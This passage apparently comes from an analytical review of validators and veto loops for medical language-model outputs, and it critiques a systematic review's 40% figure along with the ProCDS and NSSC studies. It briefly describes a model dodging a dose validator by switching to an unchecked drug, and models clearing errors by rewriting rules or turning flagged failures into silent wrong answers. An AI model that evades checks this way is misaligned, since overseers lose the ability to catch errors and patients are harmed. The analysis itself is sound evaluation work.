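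If the system stopped there, 125 patients would get no answer. If the model instead tries again for each of them, and each new attempt independently has the same 10% chance of being wrong, the validator releases about 109 of the 125 new drafts. About 2.5 of those are wrong, which is again 2.3%. About 16 patients still have no answer after the second attempt, and about 2 after the third. Retries therefore give almost every patient an answer without changing the error rate among released answers.

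Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that this holds in general. Let a be the probability that a draft is both right and accepted, here 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Let s be the probability that a draft is accepted at all, here 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. With N independent attempts, the probability that the user ends up with a right answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor is coverage, the chance that some attempt passes. It rises from 87.5% with one attempt to 98.4% with two and 99.8% with three. The first factor, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 0.855/0.875 = 97.7% and doesn't depend on N. Even with a thousand attempts, 2.3% of accepted answers would be wrong. The number of patients with a wrong answer would rise from 20 to almost 23 per 1,000, because more patients would get an answer.

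A validator that catches more wrong drafts would lower the 2.3%. If it caught 90% of them instead of 80%, 10 of 865 released answers would be wrong, or 1.2%. Halving the model's own error rate would have about the same effect. Eliminating all false vetoes would lower the figure only to 2.2%, though false vetoes still matter because they affect patients and cause extra attempts.

A hospital can read the 12.5% directly from its log, but the other two figures require expert review. To find the 36%, a qualified reviewer has to judge which rejected drafts were right. To find the 2.3%, a qualified reviewer has to check released answers for errors, and a sample of 100 would contain about two.

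### Why later attempts can be worse

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some cases are harder than others. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, a small Llama model solved competition problems 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

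The same unevenness can raise the error rate. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients are easy cases, for which 5% of first drafts are wrong, and 100 are hard cases, for which 55% are wrong. Overall, 10% of first drafts are still wrong, and the validator is unchanged.

| Attempt | Answers released | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Second | 97 | 5.9 | 6.1% |
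| Third | 18 | 2.4 | 13.6% |

Hard cases make up 10% of all cases, but 37% of those that need a second attempt and 76% of those that need a third. An answer that passes on the third attempt is therefore about six times as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first, even though the same validator checks both. Across all three attempts, 2.9% of released answers are wrong.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted and human experts then rechecked. When two attempts were enough to get an accepted solution, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The share was 35% when it took three or four attempts and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models that did the same rechecking judged far fewer solutions wrong, at most 24.4% in the last group. These percentages can't be applied to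 medicine, but the share of wrong solutions rises with the number of attempts, as the arithmetic predicts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming, with limited software tests as the verifier. The share of false passes grew with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and slowly for others. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. When they set the harm high enough, the best number was zero. For a medical rule, the point at which it is better to make no attempt depends on how much a wrong answer and a missing answer would each harm the patient.

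Feedback can also lead the model to replace an error that the validator can detect with one that it can't. Suppose the validator has twice rejected the model's dose of an antibiotic. The model may well switch to another antibiotic for which nobody has coded a limit, and that draft will pass whatever its dose. For this reason, and because of the sorting of hard cases, it would be sensible to show the clinician how many attempts an answer took.

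### What feedback can add

In principle, a good error message makes the second draft better than the first, so the 2.3% should fall, but only slightly. If feedback halved the error rate of every second draft, from 10% to 5%, 2.1% of released answers would be wrong after two rounds. If every rejected draft led to a right one, the figure would still be 2.0%, because the 20 wrong drafts that passed the first check never return to the model. Good feedback probably helps more in the hard cases, where it could stop the error rate from climbing with each attempt.

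The loop also risks changing correct answers, because 36% of the error messages in this example flag a draft that was correct, and the answer changes when the model follows them.

Researchers have studied whether feedback works better than simply asking again, mostly with programs, proofs and puzzles. Several of the results are discouraging. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared up to eight retries with and without feedback on 378 short programming tasks. The smallest model solved 74.9% of the tasks when it got only the original prompt each time, but 68.8% when the prompt also contained its failed program and the test results. Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started fresh. The penalty shrank as models improved, and it was too small to distinguish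 from chance for the largest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters and is still tiny by current standards.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the error message from the failed attempt. They used proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so false passes were not an issue. Each model got four tries at each problem:

| Added to the request for a new proof | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
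|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 solved | 34 solved |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Error message only | 41 | 30 |

The last three prompts also mentioned that an earlier attempt had failed. The error message offset most of the harm from showing the failed proof to Qwen, but it didn't help DeepSeek-Prover at all. Neither model did clearly better with any form of feedback than with a plain retry. Because most of the harm came from the failed proof, these results support the prompt format in Gorenshtein and colleagues' algorithm, which includes the errors but leaves out the rejected draft.

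Other experiments favor feedback. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repair with error messages matched or beat fresh attempts on a programming benchmark for all but the smallest of four models. The fresh attempts were also sampled more randomly, so any difference may not be due to the error messages alone. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that verifier feedback beat independent restarts by about 14 percentage points on planning problems set on random grids.

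Part of the disagreement may come down to what the message contains. Ray and Goyal had two small models play 50 text-based games, in which the model had to submit a working list of commands within four calls. They varied what the model learned after an invalid command:

| Message after an invalid command | Games won, Qwen (14 billion parameters) | Games won, Llama (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The command is invalid | 14 | 8 |
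| Which command failed and where | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus a list of valid commands | 36 | 29 |

The list of alternatives accounted for nearly all of the gain. Whether the message was in prose or a structured format made almost no difference.

A dosing rule can easily list the permitted doses. For drug A, the message can read "100 mg a day proposed, filtration rate 24, maximum 50 mg a day" instead of "dose not allowed". But if the message leaves only one reasonable dose, the model will probably copy it. The rule has then in effect determined the dose, and the loop comes close to substitution. A rule that only forbids a combination of two drugs contains no alternative to list.

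Ray and Goyal also ran a small experiment that corresponds to the 20 wrong drafts. On 15 programming tasks, the validator could run only one test per task, and a fuller set of tests stayed hidden until the end. All 15 of Qwen's first answers passed the visible test, but one was wrong. Because that answer had passed, the validator sent no feedback on it, so changing the type of feedback could not have helped.

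### Why the check comes from outside the model

Asking the model to check its own answer would be much simpler, but it may not improve the answer. In the best-known evidence against this approach, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when they had to correct it without outside help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) retested the idea with five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that whether self-correction helps depends on the task.

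Self-correction worked best on logic puzzles in which a proposed solution is easy to check against explicit conditions. On these puzzles, it removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On harder questions with no such check, that share reached 13.25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of multiple-choice questions. The model changed only 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right, so self-correction did not improve its accuracy. The strongest models tested, from Google's Gemini Pro line, gained little on these questions, possibly because they already check their answers while reasoning.

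*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports more positive results for both approaches. Models in its benchmark improved with and without outside resources, though more steadily with them. The flat claim that models can't correct themselves is therefore out of date, but a more specific worry remains. A model that reviews its own answer has the same biases that produced the error, which is why *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) uses an outside check. If the model has wrongly learned that drug A needs no adjustment for the kidneys, it will probably write the wrong dose and then approve it. Its catch rate might be 80% on average but close to zero for the errors it makes most consistently.

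Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting can make things worse, because a mistake that most of the judges share is then almost certain to pass.

Asking the same question again is also an unreliable way to check a dose. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six free chatbots on three difficult cases of antibiotic dosing in patients with kidney injury, between July and September 2025. When the same person repeated the same prompt, the recommended daily dose sometimes stayed the same and sometimes varied by up to 1000%, which made the highest dose up to eleven times the lowest. Experts may also accept a range of doses in these cases, and the chatbots are now more than a year old. Still, with this much variation,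 a retry has a real chance of producing a better dose, but someone or something else has to decide which dose is acceptable.

### Logic for the inputs, similarity for the outputs

Sigloch and Benzmüller's own system, HAIMEDA, shows how much of such a check can be exact. It helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. Like clinical notes, these reports mix coded facts with free text, although the task is very different from patient care. For confidentiality, the system runs on local hardware with a small language model of 8 billion parameters.

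The first check takes place before the model writes anything. A program tests whether the input for a chapter of the report is complete, using a tableau, the branching proof method that ISA's prompt describes. One of its rules, in plain logic, is:

(device type and serial number and category) or (category and damage description and party involved)

Each side of the "or" becomes a branch. If the serial number is missing, the first branch fails, but the second can still succeed. If both fail, the program blocks the model from writing. Another rule also requires a failure mode and a risk class, but only if the input contains a safety-critical term. Less serious problems trigger a warning, and the expert can continue.

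The second check compares the finished text with the input. For dates, identifiers and numbers, the program matches values even when their formats differ, so 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024. Free-text statements have no exact match, so the program converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures its similarity to statements in the input. It flags statements that score below a threshold for the expert as possible inventions. HAIMEDA can therefore block on the input side, but it only warns about problems in the output and leaves the correction to a person.

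Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each part 100 times with material that included deliberate errors and omissions:

| Check | Inventions detected | Omissions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Logic rules on the input | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, identifiers and numbers in the output | 83% | 90% |
| Set phrases in the output | 76% | 90% |
| Free-text statements in the output | 72% | 65% |

Only the check on the input carries a guarantee. The tableau method is sound and complete for rules of this kind, so it never accepts an input that breaks them or rejects one that satisfies them. The guarantee covers whether the required fields are present and consistent with each other, but not whether a serial number is the right one or what the model will write. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) makes the same point about a logic solver for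 clinical guidelines, whose output is "formally correct relative to its input". Language models translated those guidelines into rules, and a recommendation from a section on type 2 diabetes could lose the condition that the patient has diabetes. The solver would then apply the recommendation to everyone.

Comparing two serial numbers is exact, but the program first has to find the serial number in the text, and its hand-written patterns don't cover every way of writing one. This helps explain the 83% for dates, identifiers and numbers. A validator for drug A would have the same difficulty with "50 mg twice a day". For free text, the choice of threshold also matters, because a stricter one would catch more inventions but flag more correct statements. The test material included correct statements as controls, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't work out what share of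 HAIMEDA's warnings are false.

The logic rules took less than 20 milliseconds, while the comparison of statements took an average of 16.6 seconds per chapter. In a trial, one expert wrote three reports with the system and three without. With the system, his total working time was 30% lower, but he spent twice as long on the final review.

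## What does the systematic review of clinical studies find?

The main evidence that a veto improves medical AI comes from the review that Gorenshtein and colleagues posted in February 2026, which also defines the four patterns. They searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies in English from January 2022 to January 2026 and found 3,166 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 2,934 records and assessed 121 papers in full. They kept 21 and excluded 100, 82 of them because the system was not neuro-symbolic by their definition.

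The 21 studies cover 18 clinical settings, including primary care, cancer, liver disease and intensive care. The smallest used 20 cases and the largest 197,761 clinical notes. Nine tested their system on an independent dataset (external validation). Only three provided the code and data needed to reproduce the work in full. All 21 appeared in 2025 or 2026, but they most often used versions of GPT-4, which are well behind today's models.

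By the authors' count, 14 studies compared their system with a baseline in numbers. The gains look like this:

| Pattern | Can the rules reject an answer? | Median gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | No | 9% | 7.7–9.9% |
| Rule-guided generation | No | 16% | 3.1–82.0% |
| Knowledge retrieval | No | 26% | 3.7–125.6% |
| Iterative validation | Yes | 40% | 5.3–60.5% |

Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that gains increase as the symbolic layer has more authority, and that the strongest results come from systems in which this layer "can veto, not just add context". They advise accepting the extra time and expense of such systems when the stakes are high. Their conclusion does not fully fit the ranges in the last column, where the two largest gains, 125.6% and 82.0%, both come from patterns in which nothing can reject an answer.

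### What a gain of 40% means

Each gain is the relative change in a study's main measure over whatever baseline the review took from that study. If accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, the gain is 40%, although only 20 more answers in every 100 are right.

Relative gains in accuracy favor systems that start from a poor baseline. Tan, Li and colleagues, in *Prolog-Driven Rule-Based Diagnostics with Large Language Models for Precise Clinical Decision Support*, sorted patients by their risk of sleep apnea. According to the review, their system raised accuracy from 82.6% to 99.5%, a relative gain of 20.5% out of a possible 21.1%. García-Barragán, Sakor and colleagues (2025), in *NSSC*, matched terms in cancer notes to standard codes and raised accuracy from 55.0% to 88.3%, a relative gain of 60.5%. That gain is three times as large as Tan's, but Tan's system removed a larger share of its baseline's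 errors, 97% compared with 74%.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. *Adaptive Knowledge Graphs Enhance Medical Question Answering* (Rezaei, Saadati Fard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, that answered 73.9% of a set of medical exam questions correctly. The review compares this with the 70.2% scored by Meditron-70B, a larger medical model, and reports a relative gain of 5%. GPT-4 scored 90.2% in the same table of results, and the system did 18% worse than that. Without its literature search, the system scored 67.2%, which makes the gain 10%, and this is the only one of the three comparisons that keeps the model the same.

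Tan's baseline also used a different model. The 82.6% came from GPT-3.5 prompted to reason step by step, and the 99.5% came from a system built on Llama 3. BERT, an older language model that the team trained for this task, reached 92.2%. With BERT as the baseline, the gain would have been 8%.

Gorenshtein and colleagues didn't pool the results in a meta-analysis because the tasks, datasets, measures and baselines differed too much. Instead, they took the median gain for each pattern. A median limits the influence of one extreme study, but it doesn't make an exam score comparable with the accuracy of coding cancer notes. The authors still treat the medians as evidence that expected accuracy rises steadily from the first pattern to the fourth, and they use this in a formula that weighs accuracy against time and cost. But a larger median gain doesn't establish higher accuracy. García-Barragán's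 system gained 60% and was still less accurate than Tan's, which gained 20%.

### Where the 40% comes from

The article gives a median for each pattern without listing the studies behind it, but readers can reconstruct the calculation from its table of results. The fourth study needed is *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* (Prenosil, Weitzel and colleagues, 2025). It uses F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a system misses facts or reports false ones.

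| Study | Task | Baseline | System | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Answering exam questions | 70.2% | 73.9% | 5.3% |
| Tan and colleagues | Sorting patients by sleep apnea risk | 82.6% | 99.5% | 20.5% |
| Prenosil and colleagues | Extracting facts from imaging reports | 0.63 | 1.00 | 58.7% |
| García-Barragán and colleagues | Coding terms in cancer notes | 55.0% | 88.3% | 60.5% |

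The median of the four gains is the midpoint of the middle two, (20.5 + 58.7) / 2 = 39.6%, which rounds to the published 40%. The lowest and highest gains match the published range exactly. Two studies had gains of about 20% or less and the other two had gains close to 60%, so none was near 40%.

The same method works for the other patterns. Gains of 3.7%, 17.3%, 33.9% and 125.6% give the median of 26% for knowledge retrieval, and gains of 3.1%, 5.7%, 26.6% and 82.0% give the median of 16% for rule-guided generation. That leaves two of the 14 comparisons for structured output. If this reconstruction is right, the gradient is based on groups of two, four, four and four studies. With means instead of medians, knowledge retrieval (45%) would rank above iterative validation (36%).

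Results for groups this small are sensitive to how the reviewers classified each study, and two of the classifications are doubtful. One is for the system by Rezaei and colleagues, which Gorenshtein and colleagues describe as knowledge retrieval in one passage and as "cyclic verification" in another. The 40% apparently depends on the second description, but the published algorithm fits the first. It finds the medical terms in a question, follows links from them through a knowledge graph, keeps the links above a confidence threshold and has the model write an answer from what it found, with no step that checks the answer or sends it back.

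The other doubtful case is a liver-disease system by Hu and colleagues, with a gain of 14.6%. The review also lists it under cyclic verification, but its gain does not seem to be in any of the four medians. Moving these two studies around changes the result considerably:

| Classification | Iterative validation | Knowledge retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| As reconstructed | 39.6% | 25.6% |
| Rezaei moved to retrieval | 58.7% | 17.3% |
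| Hu added to iterative validation | 20.5% | 25.6% |
| Both changes | 39.6% | 17.3% |
| Hu added to retrieval instead | 39.6% | 17.3% |

Iterative validation stays ahead in four of the five rows, and correcting the Rezaei classification alone increases its lead, so not all of the doubts weaken the review's conclusion. But the figure can be 21%, 40% or 59% depending on how two studies are classified, which makes it too unstable to quote as the benefit of a veto.

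It isn't clear that the other three studies tested a veto either. Tan's system delegates the diagnosis to a logic engine. In García-Barragán's, rules propose candidate codes and a language model then chooses among them, so the model acts after the rules. Prenosil's system uses GPT-4 to extract candidate facts and connects it to a rule-based expert system, which is closer to what the review describes.

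### Figures that do not match

The review's text and tables are inconsistent about how trustworthy the 21 studies are. The authors assessed the studies with an adapted version of PROBAST, a standard tool for judging whether flaws in a study could have distorted its results. It covers the choice of participants, the predictors (the information the system uses), the outcome and the analysis.

| Studies at high risk of bias | According to the text | According to the table |
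|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21 | 6 |
| Because of the analysis | 19 | 3 |
| Because of the participants | 7 | 5 |

The two sets of ratings seem to follow different rules. In their methods section, Gorenshtein and colleagues say they did not count missing calibration data against a study unless it claimed to predict risks. (Calibration is the match between a system's stated probabilities and how often it turns out to be right.) In their results section, however, they list missing calibration among the most common reasons for the 19 high ratings. The table seems to follow the more lenient rule. For instance, it shows a low rating for a proof of concept on diabetes in pregnancy that measured how closely the system's wording matched a reference text, even though Gorenshtein and colleagues criticize heavy reliance on such measures in their results section.

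Some of the low ratings are hard to defend under any rule. The table's justification for Prenosil's low rating is that deterministic logic reduces the risk of random bias and that the system keeps a complete audit trail. Those are properties of the system, but PROBAST is supposed to assess the study. Researchers can still test a deterministic program on too few reports or on unrepresentative ones.

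How reliable the 40% figure is depends on which set of ratings is used. In the table, only one of the four studies behind the figure, Rezaei's, is rated high risk, mainly because it used exam questions instead of patient data, but in the text all four are rated high risk. The abstract repeats the stricter ratings, so they are presumably the ones the authors intended, and using them is safer.

The largest gain in the review also has two values, 125.6% in the text and 226% in the table. It comes from a system that looks for emergencies among the messages patients send to their doctors. The text and the table both give F1 scores of 0.88 for the system and 0.27 for the model with a prompt alone. The correct gain for those scores is 226%, since 0.88 / 0.27 is 3.26. A baseline of 0.39 would give 125.6%, which suggests that the authors changed the baseline and didn't update every figure. The median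 gain for knowledge retrieval is 26% with either value, because this study has the highest gain in its group in both cases.

Several smaller figures don't fit either:

- The table contains 15 numerical gains, not 14. Their median is 17%, while the text gives an overall median of 21.9%. Leaving out any one of the 15 raises the median to 19% at most.
- The smallest gain in the text is 3.1%, but no row of the table is below 3.7%.
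- The 40% is a median in most places and a mean in one. The mean of the four reconstructed gains is 36%.
- The article has two different registration numbers in PROSPERO, the public register where reviewers record their plans in advance.
- Some rows of the table carry an author's name that heads no entry in the reference list, and others carry the reference number of a different study.

These discrepancies are minor individually, but together they suggest that nobody checked the tables against the text before posting, and they make it time-consuming to trace a gain back to its source study. Gorenshtein and colleagues posted the article as a preprint, and no corrected or journal version seems to have followed.

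The review acknowledges several limits. The sizes of the gains are hard to compare because the studies differ in tasks, symbolic components and measures. Many of the studies relied on old records or benchmarks, few had external validation, and models change so quickly that results are hard to reproduce. Disappointing results probably went unpublished or unreported, according to the review. This could inflate the gains of all four patterns, and with only four studies in a group, a single unpublished failure could change the median a great deal. The discussion adds that the reported gains often come from narrow tasks and carefully prepared knowledge sources.

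### A comparison that would isolate the veto

The authors argue that rules help more when they can reject an answer than when they only inform it. To test this, researchers would have to keep the model, the rules and the cases the same and change only whether the system acts on the validator's verdict. With the veto off, the system would record the verdict but still release the model's first draft. Both versions could start from the same drafts, so any difference in results would come from the patients whose drafts the validator rejected.

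The rules can also go into the prompt, which makes four possible systems:

| | Veto off | Veto on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules not in the prompt | Model alone | Rules only check |
| Rules in the prompt | Context-only layer | Rules inform and check |

A study that compares the model alone with the system in the bottom right corner changes two things at once. If that system does better, the prompt may account for the whole improvement. The relevant comparison for the authors' claim is along the bottom row, where the model has the rules in both cases.

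Regeneration also complicates the comparison, because the system with the veto gets extra attempts. A useful control would reject the same share of drafts at random and let the model try again. If random rejection helped as much as the validator did, the rules' verdicts would have contributed nothing.

Researchers would also have to count the patients who get no answer. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, a veto without retries raised accuracy among the released answers from 90% to 97.7%, which the review's method would record as a relative gain of 8.6%. But the share of all patients who got a right answer fell from 90% to 85.5%, a relative loss of 5%. Readers can't tell whether a study's gain came with a similar loss unless the study reports how often its system abstained. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that the studies reported abstentions inconsistently.

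Among the four studies behind the 40%, Tan and colleagues come close to an on-off comparison. They measured accuracy before and after the step in which their system revises its facts and rules in response to errors from the logic engine. With Llama 3 and complete patient records, accuracy was 99.38% before this step and 99.49% after it, so the step accounts for about 0.1 of the 17 percentage points by which the whole system beat the baseline in the review. The step made more difference when the team hid two pieces of information about each of a random 10% of patients, raising accuracy from 84.9% to 91.4%.

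## What did the rules contribute in the studies with the largest gains?

The 40% that Gorenshtein and colleagues report for a veto comes from four systems. Only one of them, which Prenosil and colleagues built for imaging reports, has a rule engine that checks what a language model has extracted. The four papers still contain useful evidence about rules, most of it in the sleep apnea study.

### A diagnosis by counting

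Tan and colleagues used the records of 1,797 patients at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Their system, ProCDS, sorts patients into high risk (moderate or severe sleep apnea) and low risk (mild or none). A patient who meets at least three of its 14 expert-approved rules counts as high risk.

The language model reads the guideline text and the patient's record, extracts the rules and facts, goes over the material again to add what it missed, and translates everything into Prolog. The Prolog engine then applies the rules and returns a risk level with the steps that led to it. This is delegation, since the model never proposes a diagnosis itself. The correction loop starts only if the engine reports an error or reaches no result. The model then revises its rules and facts, and the engine runs again. In the experiments, one revision was usually enough to help.

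There is no proposed answer to check, so an "error" here means that the program failed, for instance because the model wrote a rule about a fact it never defined. The model is allowed to repair the rules as well as the facts. That would be a strange thing to allow in a safety layer, because the model could clear an error by deleting the rule that caused it. The paper doesn't report how often a revision changed a rule.

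The review's comparison mixed two models, but the paper also has results for ProCDS running on GPT-3.5, which allow a comparison with the same model throughout. The last two columns are for records from which the team had removed information, either at random or by targeting items that matter to several rules, such as body mass index (BMI):

| Accuracy with GPT-3.5 | Complete records | Random items hidden | Key items hidden |
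|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, direct answer | 85.18% | 79.18% | 82.30% |
| Model alone, step-by-step reasoning | 82.58% | 82.80% | 84.14% |
| ProCDS before correction | 98.99% | 80.63% | 89.81% |
| ProCDS after correction | 99.55% | 85.14% | 91.65% |

With complete records, ProCDS beats the model's direct answers by 14.4 percentage points, of which 13.8 come before any correction and 0.56 come from the correction loop. With Llama 3, the loop adds 0.11 points, but the rest of the gain has no proper baseline because the paper doesn't report a result for Llama 3 alone. A conference reviewer suggested adding one, according to the published reviews of Tan and colleagues' paper, but the final version doesn't include it.

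The correction loop does help when random items are missing, which is the harder and more realistic condition. Before correction, ProCDS scores only 1.5 points higher than GPT-3.5's direct answers and 2.2 points lower than its step-by-step reasoning. The loop then adds 4.5 points with GPT-3.5 and 6.6 with Llama 3. Even after correction, the GPT-3.5 version (85.1%) scores below three older models that the team trained for the task, BERT (86.5%), BioGPT (85.8%) and GatorTron (88.1%). The Llama 3 version (91.4%) scores higher than all three.

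This kind of help is less clearly safe. Tan and colleagues describe the revision as a way of "filling in any gaps in the data". If a record contains height and weight but not BMI, the model can calculate the missing value. If the weight is missing too, the model can only guess, and a correct guess raises the accuracy score as much as a correct calculation. In a clinic, someone should weigh the patient instead. The paper doesn't distinguish between gaps the model filled using the rest of the record and gaps it filled by guessing.

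### Wrong answers without an error message

Tan and colleagues also report how many errors the engine flagged before and after correction. Combining these counts with the accuracy figures gives the number of wrong diagnoses the engine never flagged. This calculation assumes that the accuracy figures cover all 1,797 patients and that a flagged case counts as wrong, since a program that fails gives no diagnosis.

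Take GPT-3.5 with random items hidden. An accuracy of 80.63% means about 348 wrong results. The engine flagged 172 of them, which leaves 176 that looked like normal diagnoses. After correction the engine still flagged 91, so the loop had cleared 81 errors, and the accuracy of 85.14% means about 267 wrong results, which is also 81 fewer. The same match appears in GPT-3.5's other two conditions (10 and 10, 33 and 33), so the assumptions are probably right. The full set looks like this:

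| Model and records | Wrong at first | Flagged | Never flagged | Wrong after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, complete | 18 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, random items hidden | 348 | 172 | 176 | 267 |
| GPT-3.5, key items hidden | 183 | 45 | 138 | 150 |
| Llama 3, complete | 11 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Llama 3, random items hidden | 272 | 205 | 67 | 154 |
| Llama 3, key items hidden | 127 | 48 | 79 | 84 |

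When key items were missing, the engine failed to flag 75% of GPT-3.5's wrong results and 62% of Llama 3's. A safety layer would most need to catch these cases because the missing information affects several rules at once.

Prolog's handling of missing facts probably explains much of this. Suppose a man meets exactly three rules, but one of them needs his BMI, which is missing. If the program has no BMI entries at all, the version of Prolog the team used normally stops with an error, and the correction loop starts. But the model may have stored all the measurements under one heading. In that case the BMI rule fails without an error, the count comes to two instead of three, and the engine returns "low risk". Errors of this type would all understate risk, since a missing sign of disease can lower the count but not raise it. The paper gives only overall accuracy, so readers can't tell how many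 of the wrong answers rated a high-risk patient as low risk.

Sending the flagged cases to a clinician would help only a little. If ProCDS with GPT-3.5 had abstained on the 91 patients whose programs still failed after correction, 176 (10.3%) of the other 1,706 would have had a wrong diagnosis.

Clearing an error message doesn't guarantee a right answer either. With Llama 3 and random items hidden, the loop cleared 127 errors, but wrong results fell by only 118. In the other nine cases, the repaired program apparently ran and gave the wrong diagnosis. The difference was larger when Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 270 school mathematics problems. Its revisions cleared 39 errors but produced only 25 more right answers, which implies that 14 visible failures became wrong answers that nothing flagged. This is worse for users, because they can see when a program fails and know not to rely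 on it.

Tan and colleagues report that they hid two items for each of a random 10% of patients, about 180 people. But GPT-3.5's wrong results rose from 18 to 348, and changes to 180 records could hardly cause 330 new errors. They told the reviewers that they chose 10% to mimic the rate of missing fields in real records, so perhaps they hid 10% of the fields, which would affect many more patients. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison before and after correction, but it makes the experiment less informative than it seems about how fast accuracy falls as records become incomplete.

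### Where the right answers came from

Doctors normally grade sleep apnea with an overnight study that counts how often the patient's breathing stops or becomes shallow. Tan and colleagues don't mention such a study as the source of their labels. In describing their dataset, they say that they established the 14 rules to classify patients as high or low risk, and that they classified patients who satisfy three or more as high risk. This most likely means that the rules produced the labels.

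If the system and the answer key use the same rules, 99.5% means that the model nearly always copied the rules and the patient's data into Prolog correctly. That is useful evidence about extraction but not about diagnostic accuracy, because a wrong diagnosis from the 14 rules would still be scored as correct. If the data were already coded, a short program without a language model would score 100%.

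The wording leaves some doubt, since the paper elsewhere mentions gold-standard diagnostic criteria. But if the labels did come from sleep studies, a simple count of signs such as body weight would match the results of those studies in 99 of 100 patients. That would be a major medical discovery, and the paper doesn't present it as one. The paper also says that ProCDS performs at the level of trained clinicians, but its results include no clinicians for comparison.

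Shared rules would also explain the size of the gap to the baselines. BERT had to learn the labeling scheme from examples, whereas ProCDS received it as an input. The paper doesn't say whether GPT-3.5 was given the rules when it answered alone. If it wasn't, part of the 14-point gain came from giving the system the labeling rules, which a prompt could have done without a logic engine. A smaller problem is that BERT and ProCDS may have been tested on different numbers of patients. BERT's 92.18% fits a test group of 358, about a fifth of the total, whereas the ProCDS figures fit all 1,797.

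### Cancer terms, where the language model has the last word

*NSSC* describes a system that finds medical phrases in Spanish notes about breast cancer and links each one to a UMLS code. A small BERT-type language model finds the phrases. A search engine then looks up each phrase in an index of UMLS terms and ranks the candidates. A filter keeps those whose spelling is at least 96% similar to the phrase. If only one code is left, the system accepts it.

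If several codes are left, GPT-4 chooses among them using the definitions and the type of phrase (such as a treatment or a tumor location). If none fits, GPT-4 can translate the phrase into English, and the search starts again. Translation helps because UMLS has far more English terms than Spanish ones.

This system has a loop in which the language model can reject candidates from the symbolic search. García-Barragán and colleagues state in their list of limitations that the language model is responsible for the final decision. The symbolic part can narrow the choice, and it can resolve an easy phrase before GPT-4 sees it, but the system doesn't check GPT-4's choice against a rule afterwards.

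The baseline in the review's comparison reverses the question as well. The 55.0% belongs to BioFalcon, an earlier tool that links terms with linguistic rules and a knowledge graph and uses no large language model. The rise from 55.0% to 88.3% therefore can't show what rules add to a model. If anything, it shows what a model adds to rules. The paper's own tests of the parts point the same way:

| What happens after the search | Accuracy | Cost for all 438 terms |
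|---|---|---|
| The system takes the top result | 54.0% | No model fee |
| GPT-3.5 chooses, with a few examples in the prompt | 44.2% | $0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 chooses, reasoning step by step | 75.1% | $0.49 |
| GPT-4 chooses, with a few examples in the prompt | 85.1% | $8.80 |
| GPT-4 chooses, reasoning step by step | 88.3% | $11.46 |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the others, because some terms have more than one correct code and a single result can't include them all. Even so, the symbolic search alone does about as well as BioFalcon, and the language model accounts for any improvement beyond that. The same search with a weaker model and a poor prompt gives 44.2%, ten points lower than the search alone. The symbolic layer had no way to veto the model's choices, which might have stopped some of the bad ones.

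GPT-4 also does more than choose from the search results. The right codes were among the top 15 results only about 78% of the time, yet the final score is ten points higher, presumably because GPT-4 translated some phrases before a second search.

The 88.3% is probably somewhat optimistic. The team used the same 438 terms to pick the search method, the similarity threshold and the prompt, and then to compare the finished system with its rivals. The benchmark also supplies the phrases, so errors in finding them in a note don't count. The score is the share of correct codes that the system returned, with no penalty for wrong ones. For "mastectomía ahorradora", a type of breast surgery, a system that returned both accepted codes and an unrelated third would get full marks. A researcher counting patients may be able to tolerate a stray code, but a rule that acts on one could wrongly block a treatment.

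### The hundredfold cost

Gorenshtein and colleagues write several times that García-Barragán's team reported a 100-fold increase in cost, and their abstract applies that figure to iterative validation in general. The NSSC paper contains no such statement. The figure most likely comes from the table above, where $11.46 is 95 times $0.12.

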